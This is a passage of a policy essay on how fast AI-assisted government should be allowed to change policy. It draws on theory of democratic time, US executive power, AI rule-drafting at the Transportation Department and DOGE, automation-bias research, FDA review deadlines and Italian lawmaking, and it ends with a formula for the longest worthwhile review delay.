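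A policy optimizer could narrow this gap. If rents jump in March and the council doesn't meet until June, weekly adjustments would keep the payment closer to what recipients need. But they would open a new gap inside the government, because the benefits office would change policy as fast as the market changes while the council, the courts and the voters kept their old pace. Rosa's worry about steering is a reason for a loose limit or none, while Wolin's warning is a reason for a frequency cap that holds the system to the democratic tempo, the pace at which a public and its institutions can learn of a change, debate it, oppose it and decide on it. We can't tell from the theory alone which danger is greater.

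Saward doubts that speed and loss of control go together. A government may regulate companies that make investment decisions very quickly, yet fail to deal with an ageing population or a warming climate, which develop over decades. He concludes that nothing very general follows from desynchronization and that much depends on the case.

The evidence for the diagnosis is also thin. Van Kersbergen admires Rosa's theory but reports that critics find it imprecise about the causes and effects of acceleration. His project would study eight democracies, partly to measure how much acceleration has occurred. Keane, in *A New Politics of Time*, questions the widespread belief that existing democracies are controlled by a fast-paced world.

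William Connolly, in *Neuropolitics* (2002), accepts that politics now moves at several speeds but sees some good in it, because a faster pace can unsettle the customs that keep minorities out of some slow, settled communities. Simon Glezos, in *The Politics of Speed* (2012), grants that technological acceleration creates problems for democratic government but thinks it also provides new tools, "in some cases introducing the possibility of greater popular participation". Saward is sympathetic to Connolly's position but finds it too general to guide the design of institutions.

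Faster decisions help an excluded group only if the group has some way to be heard. Suppose the imaginary city refuses to pay anyone without a fixed address, and the rule has survived ten annual reviews because homeless people have no organization and few votes. A system that surveyed them could identify the problem in a week and immediately propose a change. But the city's system surveys only people who already receive the payment, so homeless people could not report the problem to it, however quickly it worked.

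### Pace as a matter of design

Saward treats pace as a design problem, in which people committed to political equality and popular control ask which devices, in what order and for whom, would let a democracy cope with fast change. He does not accept either of the choices that critics of acceleration seem to face, speeding democracy up or slowing the world down, as a general answer.

Some procedures add time to decisions. A legislature can send a bill to a specialist committee, pause for public comment, run a pilot project or hold a referendum in several stages. Others give people a chance to deliberate. In participatory budgeting, residents help decide how to spend public money, and a citizens' jury examines one proposal in detail. The imaginary city could ask a jury of residents to examine the optimizer's goal once a year and delay any unusually large change to allow public comment.

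Other items on his list of eight don't involve delay. They include strong local government, more self-government for associations such as schools and welfare agencies, and wider constitutional rights, such as a guaranteed minimum income. For some harms, a right is a better remedy than a rate limit. If the city guaranteed every recipient at least 90 a week, they would get that much whether the system changed the payment once a year or once an hour.

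*The challenge of instant democracy* (Zielonka, 2023) also recommends that different decisions move at different speeds. Zielonka believes that democracy naturally slows decisions, but he would call it a crime to react slowly to a pandemic or global warming. He would begin by separating decisions that need slow and wise input from those that governments can handle quickly. He complains that governments now improvise, sometimes letting constitutional changes slip through during an emergency while urgent matters get stuck in partisan disputes.

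In the imaginary city, the council could decide slowly on the goal, the range of payments and who is eligible, and let the system adjust the payment quickly within that range. Whoever chooses which decisions go to the council and which to the system has a good deal of power, because that choice determines what the public will get to debate. Saward acknowledges that design can become an exercise for elites and argues that it should involve a wide variety of people. He doesn't say how long any particular delay should last, or how to choose when two devices conflict.

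He does note that politicians can present one pace in public and keep another in private. A mayor may promise urgent action and then consult widely in private, or appear calm while pushing through a quick solution. An optimizer would make the second easy, because the council could hold quarterly debates while the system changed the payment every week, and residents who watched only the debates would think policy was moving slowly. A public record of every change, with its date and size, would make the faster pace harder to hide.

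A fixed calendar of reviews may not be enough either. Barbehön and Gebhardt describe a tradition, including Wolin and the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, that finds democracy in the moments when people interrupt the existing order. On this view, a council that meets every quarter has not secured democracy if residents can't force it to meet when they are angry. The city could let a petition with enough signatures trigger a review.

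### If voters approved the speed in advance

The city might hold a referendum on letting the system change the payment every week for four years, between 90 and 110, to raise recipients' average life satisfaction. If the campaign is thorough, voters understand the risks, and a majority says yes, the council then has to decide whether it still needs a rate limit.

Democracies already delegate in roughly this way. The British government sets an inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it, usually at eight meetings a year. Parliament doesn't vote on each change. But the committee's members are people whom Parliament can question, and except in emergencies its timetable limits how often rates can change.

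The referendum largely answers the argument from ownership, because voters chose the goal, the range and the speed. This answer weakens as the electorate changes. If people who come of age or move to the city replace 2 per cent of voters each year, then after four years about 8 per cent of the electorate will have had no part in the decision, and after twenty years about a third. This authorization avoids most of the problem because it expires.

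The argument from judgement partly holds, because voters can think hard about a goal and still not foresee its consequences. Suppose the system finds a payment that makes 9,500 recipients 0.1 points more satisfied with their lives and 500 recipients a full point less satisfied. The average rises by 0.045 points, so the system has done what the voters asked, but many of them might reject the result if they saw it. To prevent this, someone accountable needs to review the outcomes regularly, including who has lost, though voters don't need to review every weekly change.

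Those 500 recipients also have a claim that the referendum didn't settle. Opponents of the whole plan could argue against it during the campaign, but the 500 couldn't organize then because nobody knew who would lose out. They still need time and a way to force a review.

Voters' advance approval of fast changes does least to meet the need for stable rules. Madison argued in *Federalist 62* that even laws "made by men of their own choice" are of little use to people if they change constantly. A majority may accept weekly changes, but that doesn't help a tenant who has to pay next month's rent. The city should therefore keep a waiting period for cuts even if voters overwhelmingly approve faster changes.

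Voters are entitled to choose a faster government than Wolin would have liked, but they must be able to change their minds at a reasonable pace. If the system can alter the payment every week and residents need a year to organize another referendum, it could make about 52 more changes before they can stop it. The council should be able to suspend the authorization by a simple majority at any meeting and return the payment to the last level the council approved. Extending the system's powers could require a longer debate and a new vote.

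All of this holds only if voters knew what they were approving. If the ballot question were only whether the city should "use AI to improve wellbeing", voters would not learn from it how far or how often the payment could change, or whose satisfaction would count. Their approval would then give the council little reason to relax any of the limits.

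## Does speed itself shift political power?

A council that can switch off its policy optimizer at any meeting may still lose power to the benefits office that runs the system, because the office acts every week and the council meets every quarter. Several writers think something similar happens to whole governments when events speed up. They mostly wrote about presidents, wars and financial crises, and only the most recent work deals with AI.

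### Why fast events may favour executives

Scheuerman gives the clearest account in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, a 2002 article on how constitutions adapt to change. He starts from the old idea that legislatures deliberate slowly, whereas an executive can act fast because one person is in charge. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist 70* that a single president could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and that quick decisions in a legislature more often do harm than good.

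Scheuerman argues that the executive is the branch best equipped to act fast, so it gains power as a fast-changing society needs more and more fast responses, without anyone having to seize that power. Supporters of the New Deal, for example, persuaded Congress to give the president more control over foreign trade by arguing that rival countries could act more quickly. His later book applies the idea to the separation of powers in general, according to Rhuthmos' *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*.

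When rents jump in the imaginary city, the benefits office might ask the council for permission to adjust the payment between council meetings. The council agrees because refusing would leave tenants short on rent. The next time rents jump, the office can adjust the payment without asking.

Power sometimes goes to judges rather than the executive. Scheuerman thinks that judges took over much of the work of updating the US Constitution because formal amendment was too slow. He admits that only systematic empirical research could show whether a faster society has really strengthened executives. He also doubts one of his own premises, because a modern executive consists of many competing agencies, even dictatorships can take a long time over simple tasks, and citizens can now exchange views in seconds. A policy optimizer would be faster than the executives he describes, since software can reset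 a payment without getting rival departments to agree.

In *Speed and Politics* (2006, first published in 1977), the French theorist Paul Virilio made the much broader claim that speed is the main force shaping civilization, ahead of class or wealth. He called the result "dromocracy", or rule by speed. Karatzogianni and Robinson (2019), in *Virilio's Parting Song*, explain his view that speed benefits whoever is fastest, that people lose the time they need for reflection, and that governments hand executive power to "automatic responses" to keep up. On this account, officials lose power too. If the benefits office lets software set the payment because its staff are too slow, the staff lose control of the decision along with the council.

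Virilio's theory is hard to test because he uses speed to explain so much, including market crashes, ecological damage and public fear. Karatzogianni and Robinson apply it to France after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when the government kept emergency powers for about two years and then put many of them into permanent law. But fear of another attack could explain those decisions on its own.

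The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule agree with Scheuerman that power shifts toward the executive, but regret it much less. Their paper *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* compares the American responses to the September 11, 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. Congress authorized military force one week after the attacks. In 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, and the House of Representatives at first refused. Share prices then fell sharply, and Congress passed a version with more oversight. Posner and Vermeule conclude that it is "practically inevitable" that legislators and judges will entrust such crises to the executive, because they know too little and the public wants action.

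In *The Executive Unbound After the Madisonian Republic*, Posner and Vermeule (2011) extended the argument to ordinary times. The Mises Institute's review, *The Executive Unbound*, quotes their view that emergencies are only the fastest-changing end of a continuum. They believe that law does little to restrain a president, and that politics and public opinion do more. In *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, Posner later rejected the reading that presidents face no limits. He pointed out that most of the new power came from Congress, which can formally take it back.

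Huq (2012), who also co-wrote the article on self-updating regulations discussed earlier, objects in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* that this underrates the law. He notes that in September 2008 the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, went down on one knee and begged the Speaker of the House for legislation, which he would have had little reason to do if he could have acted alone. Congress also used its control of spending to stop President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay. In Huq's view, law and politics restrain a president together, because a president's opponents need legal powers to have any effect.

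Two emergencies aren't enough to show that speed caused the transfer of power, because both were also large and frightening. A slow disaster on the same scale might have had the same effect. Even if Posner and Vermeule are right, their theory gives little reason to expect public opinion to restrain an optimizer. Public opinion can restrain a president who proposes a $700 billion bailout because everybody hears about it, but few people would hear about thirteen small changes to an unemployment payment.

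### When overseers see one change in ten

Suppose a council committee can properly examine 12 changes a year, spending a month on each. If the benefits office's AI system makes 120 changes a year, the committee can examine only a tenth of them, or spend three days on each instead of a month. The committee's legal powers are the same, but the benefits office now makes most of its changes without proper examination.

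Suppose also that one change in twelve harms recipients in a way that a month's examination would reveal. With 12 changes a year, the committee finds the one harmful change. With 120, ten are harmful, and if the committee picks 12 changes at random, it will find one of the ten on average and miss nine. In about one year out of three it will find none, and members may then conclude that the system is working well.

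The committee could do better by examining the 12 changes that move the most money. It would have to draw up that list itself from the city's records, because if the benefits office or its software supplied the list, the office would be choosing which of its decisions the committee examined.

A frequency cap of 12 changes a year would solve the problem directly, whereas a step cap would still allow 120 small changes. Hiring more staff helps only if staffing grows as fast as the number of changes. If the committee doubled its capacity while the system made ten times as many changes, it would see only a fifth of them.

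### When a change becomes costly to undo

An office that acts first also benefits when people adapt to the change. Suppose the optimizer raises the payment from 100 to 110 the day after a council meeting. The council would have preferred the old rule and values the difference at 300,000. But recipients start signing leases they can afford only on 110, and each week adds 50,000 to the cost of going back. After six weeks, reversing the change is no longer worthwhile. The council meets in week thirteen, when a reversal would cost 650,000, so it keeps a rule it would have rejected if the office had asked first.

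The office may not have planned this, but officials who understood the pattern could schedule every controversial change for the day after a meeting. The council could prevent that by reviewing large changes before they take effect. Automatic expiry would also help, because recipients would know not to sign a long lease that relies on a payment that might end.

Evidence that fast changes stick is mixed. Huq discusses two explanations from the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith for why President Obama kept many of President Bush's counterterrorism policies. One is that officials had built the policies too deeply into the security system to remove them. The other is that the policies survived because Congress and the courts had examined and amended them. Huq finds it plausible that agencies defend policies in which they have invested, but he leaves the question of which cause matters more to future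 research.

Other policies are very easy to reverse. Government Executive (2026) quotes the view that every new party in the White House immediately reverses its predecessor's guidance and other documents that rank below formal regulations. The advantage of moving first probably depends on whether people have committed money or made plans in the meantime. A tenant with a lease has done so, but a company that received a guidance letter last month may not have.

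### The Transportation Department's thirty-day target

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, to write regulations. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. He had Gemini produce a sample proposal, but one employee said the document appeared to lack the text of the regulation.

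The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted staff to turn an idea into a complete draft in 30 days. The draft would then go to the White House office that reviews federal rules. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues that the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone."

If the department tries to flood the public with proposals, outside groups may be unable to keep up. A safety group with two lawyers might be able to study a dozen proposals a year. If the department published 120, the group would have to ignore most of them. The department also has less capacity to check its own drafts, since it has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

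Faster drafting alone doesn't mean that rules take legal effect sooner. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) lists the steps that remain after drafting. An agency must generally publish its proposal, consider public comments, and justify the final rule in detail. The comments can number in the hundreds of thousands, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning is poor. Suppose a rule takes six months to draft and another 18 to get through these steps. Cutting the drafting to one month would shorten the total from 24 months to 19, or by about a fifth.

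One of the department's own rules, on the procedures for making and enforcing regulations, shows how long the steps after drafting can take. The department proposed it on 16 May 2025, received only eighteen comments, and issued the final version more than eleven months later, on 27 April 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rule took effect a month after that.

AI could also shorten those later steps, for instance by drafting replies to comments. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, thinks there are reasonable but untested arguments that an agency breaks the law if its staff merely proofread what a model has written. If courts accept these arguments, officials will have to work through the reasoning themselves, and the department will save much less time.

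ProPublica's report is good evidence of what some officials want, but it doesn't show that power has moved. At the time of the report, the department had used AI to draft only one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

### More procedure, but mostly for new rules

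The April 2026 rule makes the 30-day target harder to meet. It restores procedures from President Trump's first term, which the Biden administration had removed in 2021. Staff must provide a cost-benefit analysis or explain why a rule doesn't need one. If nobody has the data for an analysis, the department is expected to commission a study, unless an urgent safety need requires immediate action. Gemini may produce a draft in 20 minutes, but it can't supply the missing data.

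The rule makes it harder to add regulations than to remove them. For each significant new regulation, the department must identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke. In the imaginary city, an equivalent rule would let the council abolish a benefit at any meeting but create one only after finding ten others to abolish. Such a limit gives an advantage to people who want fewer rules, whichever party later wins an election.

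The department also dropped its references to a monthly report on significant rules in progress. It relies instead on the Unified Agenda, a list of planned federal rules that the government is supposed to publish twice a year. But by mid-2026 the government had published neither the autumn 2025 nor the spring 2026 edition, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*. Without the list, opponents may not learn of a rule until the proposal appears, and so lose months of preparation.

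### The plan to halve federal regulation

A much larger plan became public in July 2025, when the Washington Post obtained documents from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk. According to PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List*, DOGE had an AI tool meant to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and help halve their number by January 2026. To meet that deadline, the government would have had to remove roughly 560 regulations a day, more than any legislature or newspaper could have followed.

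According to Geek News Central's *DOGE has built an AI tool* (2025), a DOGE presentation claimed that the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had written all its deregulation with it. At the state level, Virginia's governor ordered all agencies to use an AI system from Vulcan Technologies to try to cut regulation by a third, McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*. She adds that no regulations limit the use of AI to write laws.

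The federal results fell far short of the target. By March 2026 the administration had removed only a handful of major rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026). Some of the repeals it counted only removed obsolete rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* notes, for example, that the Department of Agriculture took credit for deleting tobacco rules whose programmes Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours deregulation, counted 59 significant deregulatory actions and 28 regulatory ones in the first half of 2026. A well-staffed committee could follow 59 deregulatory actions in six months.

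These counts cover all deregulation, so they can't show how much AI contributed. They do show that an executive with a fast tool and a strong wish to use it moved far more slowly than it had planned. Legal procedure, staff losses and the difficulty of finding 100,000 rules that anyone would want to remove probably all slowed it.

In a presidential memorandum, the administration argued that recent Supreme Court decisions allow agencies to "immediately repeal" certain rules without public notice and comment, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. If courts agree, software could draft a repeal that becomes law within days, and the speed of drafting would matter a great deal.

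It is uncertain how courts would respond. The "good cause" exception already lets agencies skip both public comment and the 30-day wait, and Posner and Vermeule think courts often accept agencies' reasons. Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound* argues that such vague standards instead give power to the courts, because judges can examine an agency's reasons more strictly whenever they choose.

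### Who gains from delay?

Slow procedures shift power too, mostly towards people who can block a decision. If five bodies must approve a change and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, it has about a 33 per cent chance of passing. Each body can also demand a concession in return for its vote. Scheuerman's example is the US Constitution, which lets 13 of the country's 99 state legislative chambers defeat an amendment that all the others support.

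Delaying a policy can also be worth money to its opponents. Suppose a pollution rule would cost ten companies 5 million a year each and benefit a million residents by 100 a year each. The residents would gain 100 million a year in total and the companies would lose 50 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company would pay up to 5 million to postpone the rule by a year, while few residents would take a day off work to defend a gain of 100. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that, for this reason, small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain.

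Bagley warned that extra procedure can help special interests, and the Transportation Department's April rule creates several openings for companies like these. Interested parties can petition the department to withdraw or change its guidance, and the department must answer within 90 days. They can also send suggestions to a regulatory reform task force outside the normal comment periods. Residents have the same rights but are less likely to have a lawyer who knows about them. Dan Goldbeck of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, told Government Executive that slowing the pace of new regulation gives industry a better idea of what to expect. Companies get this benefit even when the rules they avoid would have protected other people.

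A slow legislature may also strengthen the executive it is supposed to restrain. Posner recalls that President Obama turned to executive orders on immigration and to regulation on climate change after Congress failed to act on either. This is another reason to apply a rate limit only to the optimizer and the office that runs it, and leave the council free to suspend the system at any meeting.

### Falling behind companies and rivals

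A government that is limited in how fast it can change policy also has to deal with people who have no such limit. Suppose the city raises the payment by 10, and landlords with pricing software raise rents by 8 within a week. The council can't respond until it meets thirteen weeks later, and until then recipients keep only 2 of the extra 10.

Lifting the cap might not help renters. If landlords take 80% of any increase in the city's housing payment, an optimizer that raised the payment weekly would mostly pass money to landlords sooner. The city would do better with another policy, such as a limit on rent increases, and the council could take its time deciding because the limit would still work if adopted months later.

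The argument is stronger where a government competes directly with an opponent, as in war or in defence against cyberattacks. Virilio traced the political importance of speed to the military need to be faster than the enemy. But the argument can justify removing almost any limit. Two countries might each drop their caps because the other could do so first, and both would end up with less oversight and no advantage. A council hearing this argument should ask what a particular rival has done and what harm the delay has done. Most decisions about benefits, parking or licence fees involve no such competition.

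### Approval by the legislature

A legislature could also decide whether the executive branch may use a powerful AI system at all. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) proposes that Congress ban AI by default in certain areas of government and then vote on each exception. The areas might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country.

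The Institute for Law & AI draws an analogy to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate doesn't vote on every civil servant because it would have no time for anything else, and one bad employee can do only limited damage. Employees can also refuse illegal orders, and they have reason to fear prosecution if they obey them. A few AI systems might eventually do the work of whole departments, much faster and without fear of prosecution. The Institute therefore thinks the design of these systems could matter as much as the choice of a department head.

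The president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results, its users and the changes officials could later make to it. Congress would negotiate and then pass an ordinary law approving only that system. The law could allow security fixes and user interface improvements but forbid new and riskier uses, much as the FDA approves a plan for future changes to medical software. It could also let the system start small and grow. Testing would not need a vote, nor would some lower-risk classes of system, such as narrow AI. Federal employees who knowingly broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

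Such a vote would suit a body that can examine only a few things a year. With twelve examinations, it could review twelve whole systems but only a tenth of 120 individual changes. The proposal sets no rate limit, though Congress could write one into each approval, for example by allowing a system to change a rule only once a quarter. Most policy optimizers would probably not need a vote, because the proposal's list concentrates on policing and security and leaves out the work of many agencies.

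The strongest objection is that Congress is already gridlocked and knows little about AI. The Institute for Law & AI proposes giving Congress a new research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. The Institute concedes that the office is unlikely to get Congress to act, but it expects disaster if the executive branch automates itself without more oversight.

The default ban changes who benefits from gridlock. At present, a president can start using an AI system and Congress has to pass a law to stop it, whereas under the ban the president would need Congress's approval first. Congress would lose that advantage once it approved a system, because the president could veto any later law withdrawing the approval, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of both houses. The proposal suggests expiry dates for particularly risky cases, but the veto would give Congress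 good reason to put one in every approval, so that a president who wanted to keep a system would have to ask Congress to renew it.

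## Do pauses and reviews catch mistakes, and when is the wait worth it?

Congress could vote on every powerful AI system, and the imaginary city's council could meet every quarter, but neither would stop a bad change unless the reviewers noticed what was wrong with it. Research on officials who check algorithms suggests that they often miss mistakes.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. Green compared these demands with studies of how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably provide the protection policymakers expect. A ban on fully automated decisions is also easy to get around, because an official can technically satisfy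 it by clicking "approve" without reading.

Officials sometimes trust software too much and sometimes too little. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, so more people stay in jail. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer may not help. In some experiments Green cites, they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

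Green thinks part of the problem is that finding an algorithm's errors is harder than making the predictions oneself. A government adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its errors.

### Who defers to a machine?

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

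Some agencies require staff to justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice. If the council did the same, approving the optimizer's payments would take one click each and rejecting one might take an afternoon, so councillors would probably reject too few. The council could require written reasons for approvals too.

Training may help people judge when to trust an algorithm's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the general public in nine countries. Each person first identified a military target, then saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public, and better at telling when to trust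 the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education and experience with AI made the difference, but they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually careful.

Expertise and motivation seem to matter too. Of the experiments reviewed in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias. The four that did not all used experts whose task resembled their ordinary work. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. A councillor who has run a welfare office and will face recipients at the next election has better reasons to look closely than those workers had.

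But careful reviewers can become less careful when a system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes similar results from his own experiments. People relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and those who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures. If he is right, the council's reviews may work well in the first year but badly by the third.

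Most of this research tests one person judging one case in a few minutes, so it can't establish whether a council would catch more errors than a lone official. A council that reviews a rule has weeks, a staff, and opponents who want to find faults. Green's criticism applies to people who check individual decisions, and he would rather have institutions decide whether to use an algorithm at all. Under his proposal, an agency would justify the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

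Reviewers can take the simple precaution of forming their own view before they see an algorithm's suggestion. Green reports evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision first, as the cadets did. In the imaginary city, each councillor could write down a payment and a reason for it before seeing the optimizer's figure.

### Faster drug approval

Research on drug approval provides evidence about whole institutions, because economists have estimated what patients gain from faster reviews and what they lose when those reviews miss a danger. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return set itself deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The agency's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications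 Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews were worth between $14 billion and $31 billion. At $100,000 for a year of life, that equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 life-years to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, so speed appeared to have done far more good than harm.

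However, the gain was calculated by converting a sum of money into life-years, and $7 billion to $11 billion of that money was extra profit for drug companies. The benefit to patients alone was $7 billion to $20 billion, or 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. The lower end of that range is not far above the maximum estimate of the harm.

The estimate of harm is also doubtful, because it relies on patients, doctors and companies to report suspected harm from drugs. From these reports, Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that its maker withdrew in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues used patient records instead, and their 2005 results imply at least 38,000 deaths. If each death took away about 16 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, Vioxx alone caused the loss of more than 600,000 life-years, about twice the highest estimate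 of the gain from speed.

Nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. But a programme that usually benefits patients can still do net harm if it lets through one dangerous product that millions of people use. A policy optimizer carries the same risk if it changes a rule that applies to everyone.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers may have hurried, or drugs with doubtful data may have taken longer to review and so reached the deadline more often.

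A later study by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li makes hurry a more plausible explanation. They found that regulators in many countries approve more drugs at the end of the month or year and before holidays, even though no formal deadline falls then. Drugs approved in these busy periods also had more safety problems. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief on the study, suggests spreading approvals more evenly and putting some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval.

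A quarterly council meeting creates the same kind of deadline. If thirteen proposals are waiting and the members want to finish by ten, the last few may get two minutes each. The council could delay anything it approves in the final hour until it confirms the decision at the next meeting.

In other ways the FDA is a poor guide to what a council could do. The agency employs full-time scientists and sees the results of clinical trials before it decides, while councillors would often see little more than a forecast. But a city can usually detect and correct a bad parking price much sooner than a regulator can detect a rare side effect.

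### Hurried lawmaking in Italy

Legislators can hurry too, and civil servants must carry out the resulting laws. *From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 75,000 Italian laws from 1948 to 2016. Italian politics became much less stable after the Cold War ended. The average parliamentary career fell from 11.5 years to 6.5, and several parliaments lasted two years instead of five.

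Parliament's output of new law rose from 261,000 words a quarter to 475,000, and the average law grew from under four pages to almost thirteen. The quality of drafting fell. Sentences became 21 per cent longer, and references to other laws doubled to about twelve per thousand words, so readers had to look up more to understand each law. Germany, which also went through the end of the Cold War and signed the same European treaty, had no comparable jump in legislation.

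Gratton and colleagues explain this with a model of reputation. Passing a reform makes a politician look competent, so she can gain from a bad one if the next election comes before it takes effect and fails. In the model, if half of all politicians are competent and half of the competent ones have a good reform to offer, an incompetent politician avoids passing a useless reform only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of taking effect before the election.

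Civil servants can carry out only so many reforms at once. When a backlog builds up, reforms take effect late and overlap, so voters can't tell which one failed. Incompetent politicians then have even less to fear from voters and pass more reforms, which adds to the backlog. Even a burst of good reforms can start this cycle.

The records of individual members of parliament fit the theory. Gratton and colleagues measured competence by earnings in the labour market. In parliaments that ended early, less competent members introduced 18 per cent more bills and passed 30 per cent more laws. Their chance of re-election was 8 to 9 percentage points above average.

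Earnings are a crude measure of competence, and badly written laws are not always harmful. The study also concerns politicians with short careers ahead of them, and an optimizer has no career. But the officials who run the optimizer do, and if their superiors judge them by how quickly they introduce changes, they have a similar reason to value activity over results. The UAE's government has told its ministers it will judge them this way.

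The backlog is a problem even if everyone has good motives. As with the bundled changes described earlier, it is hard to tell which of several overlapping changes did the harm. This is a reason for a frequency cap even when every proposal looks good.

### Calculating the longest worthwhile wait

A review that misses most mistakes can still be worth having if the mistakes are serious enough. Let p be the share of the optimizer's changes that are harmful, h the harm each one does per year, and L the number of years before someone reverses it. If the review blocks a share q of the harmful changes, it prevents an average harm of p × q × h × L for each change it examines.

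The other changes, a share 1 − p, are good. If each is worth b a year, a wait of w years costs an average of (1 − p) × b × w. The wait is worthwhile if

p × q × h × L > (1 − p) × b × w

The longest worthwhile wait is therefore

w = (p × q × h × L) / ((1 − p) × b)

Suppose one change in ten is harmful, a review catches half of the harmful ones, and a harmful change does as much damage per year as a good one does good. Suppose also that without a review the damage would last three years. The review then prevents an average of 0.15 years of damage per change, while a year's wait loses an average of 0.9 years of benefit. The longest worthwhile wait is therefore 0.15/0.9 of a year, or two months. If the review catches only a tenth of harmful changes, the limit falls to about twelve days.

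The table keeps p at 0.1 and varies the other assumptions.

| Share of harmful changes caught (q) | Yearly harm compared with yearly benefit (h/b) | Years before reversal (L) | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 months |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 12 days |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 days |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 20 months |
| 0.1 | 1 | 30 | 4 months |

Better monitoring can replace much of the waiting. If the city surveys recipients after each change and can reverse a mistake within six months instead of three years, the longest worthwhile wait falls from two months to ten days.

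The council should usually end a review before the longest worthwhile wait, because at that point the review's benefits only equal the losses from waiting. In the two-month example, an extra month is worthwhile only if it allows reviewers to catch another 25 per cent of all harmful changes. That might happen if staff spend the month interviewing recipients, but not if the proposal sits in a queue.

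Under the formula, a harmful change that passes review lasts L years whenever it starts, so delaying it does not reduce the harm. The formula also leaves out good changes that reviewers wrongly reject, so it overstates their reliability. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that result.

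Suppose the council wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good changes and approves each of them a year later. These delays lose 0.045b per change reviewed. If the review catches half of harmful changes, it saves 0.15b, so the longest worthwhile wait falls from two months to about six weeks. If it catches only a tenth, it saves 0.03b, which is less than the delays lose, so the review does more harm than good even if it takes no time.

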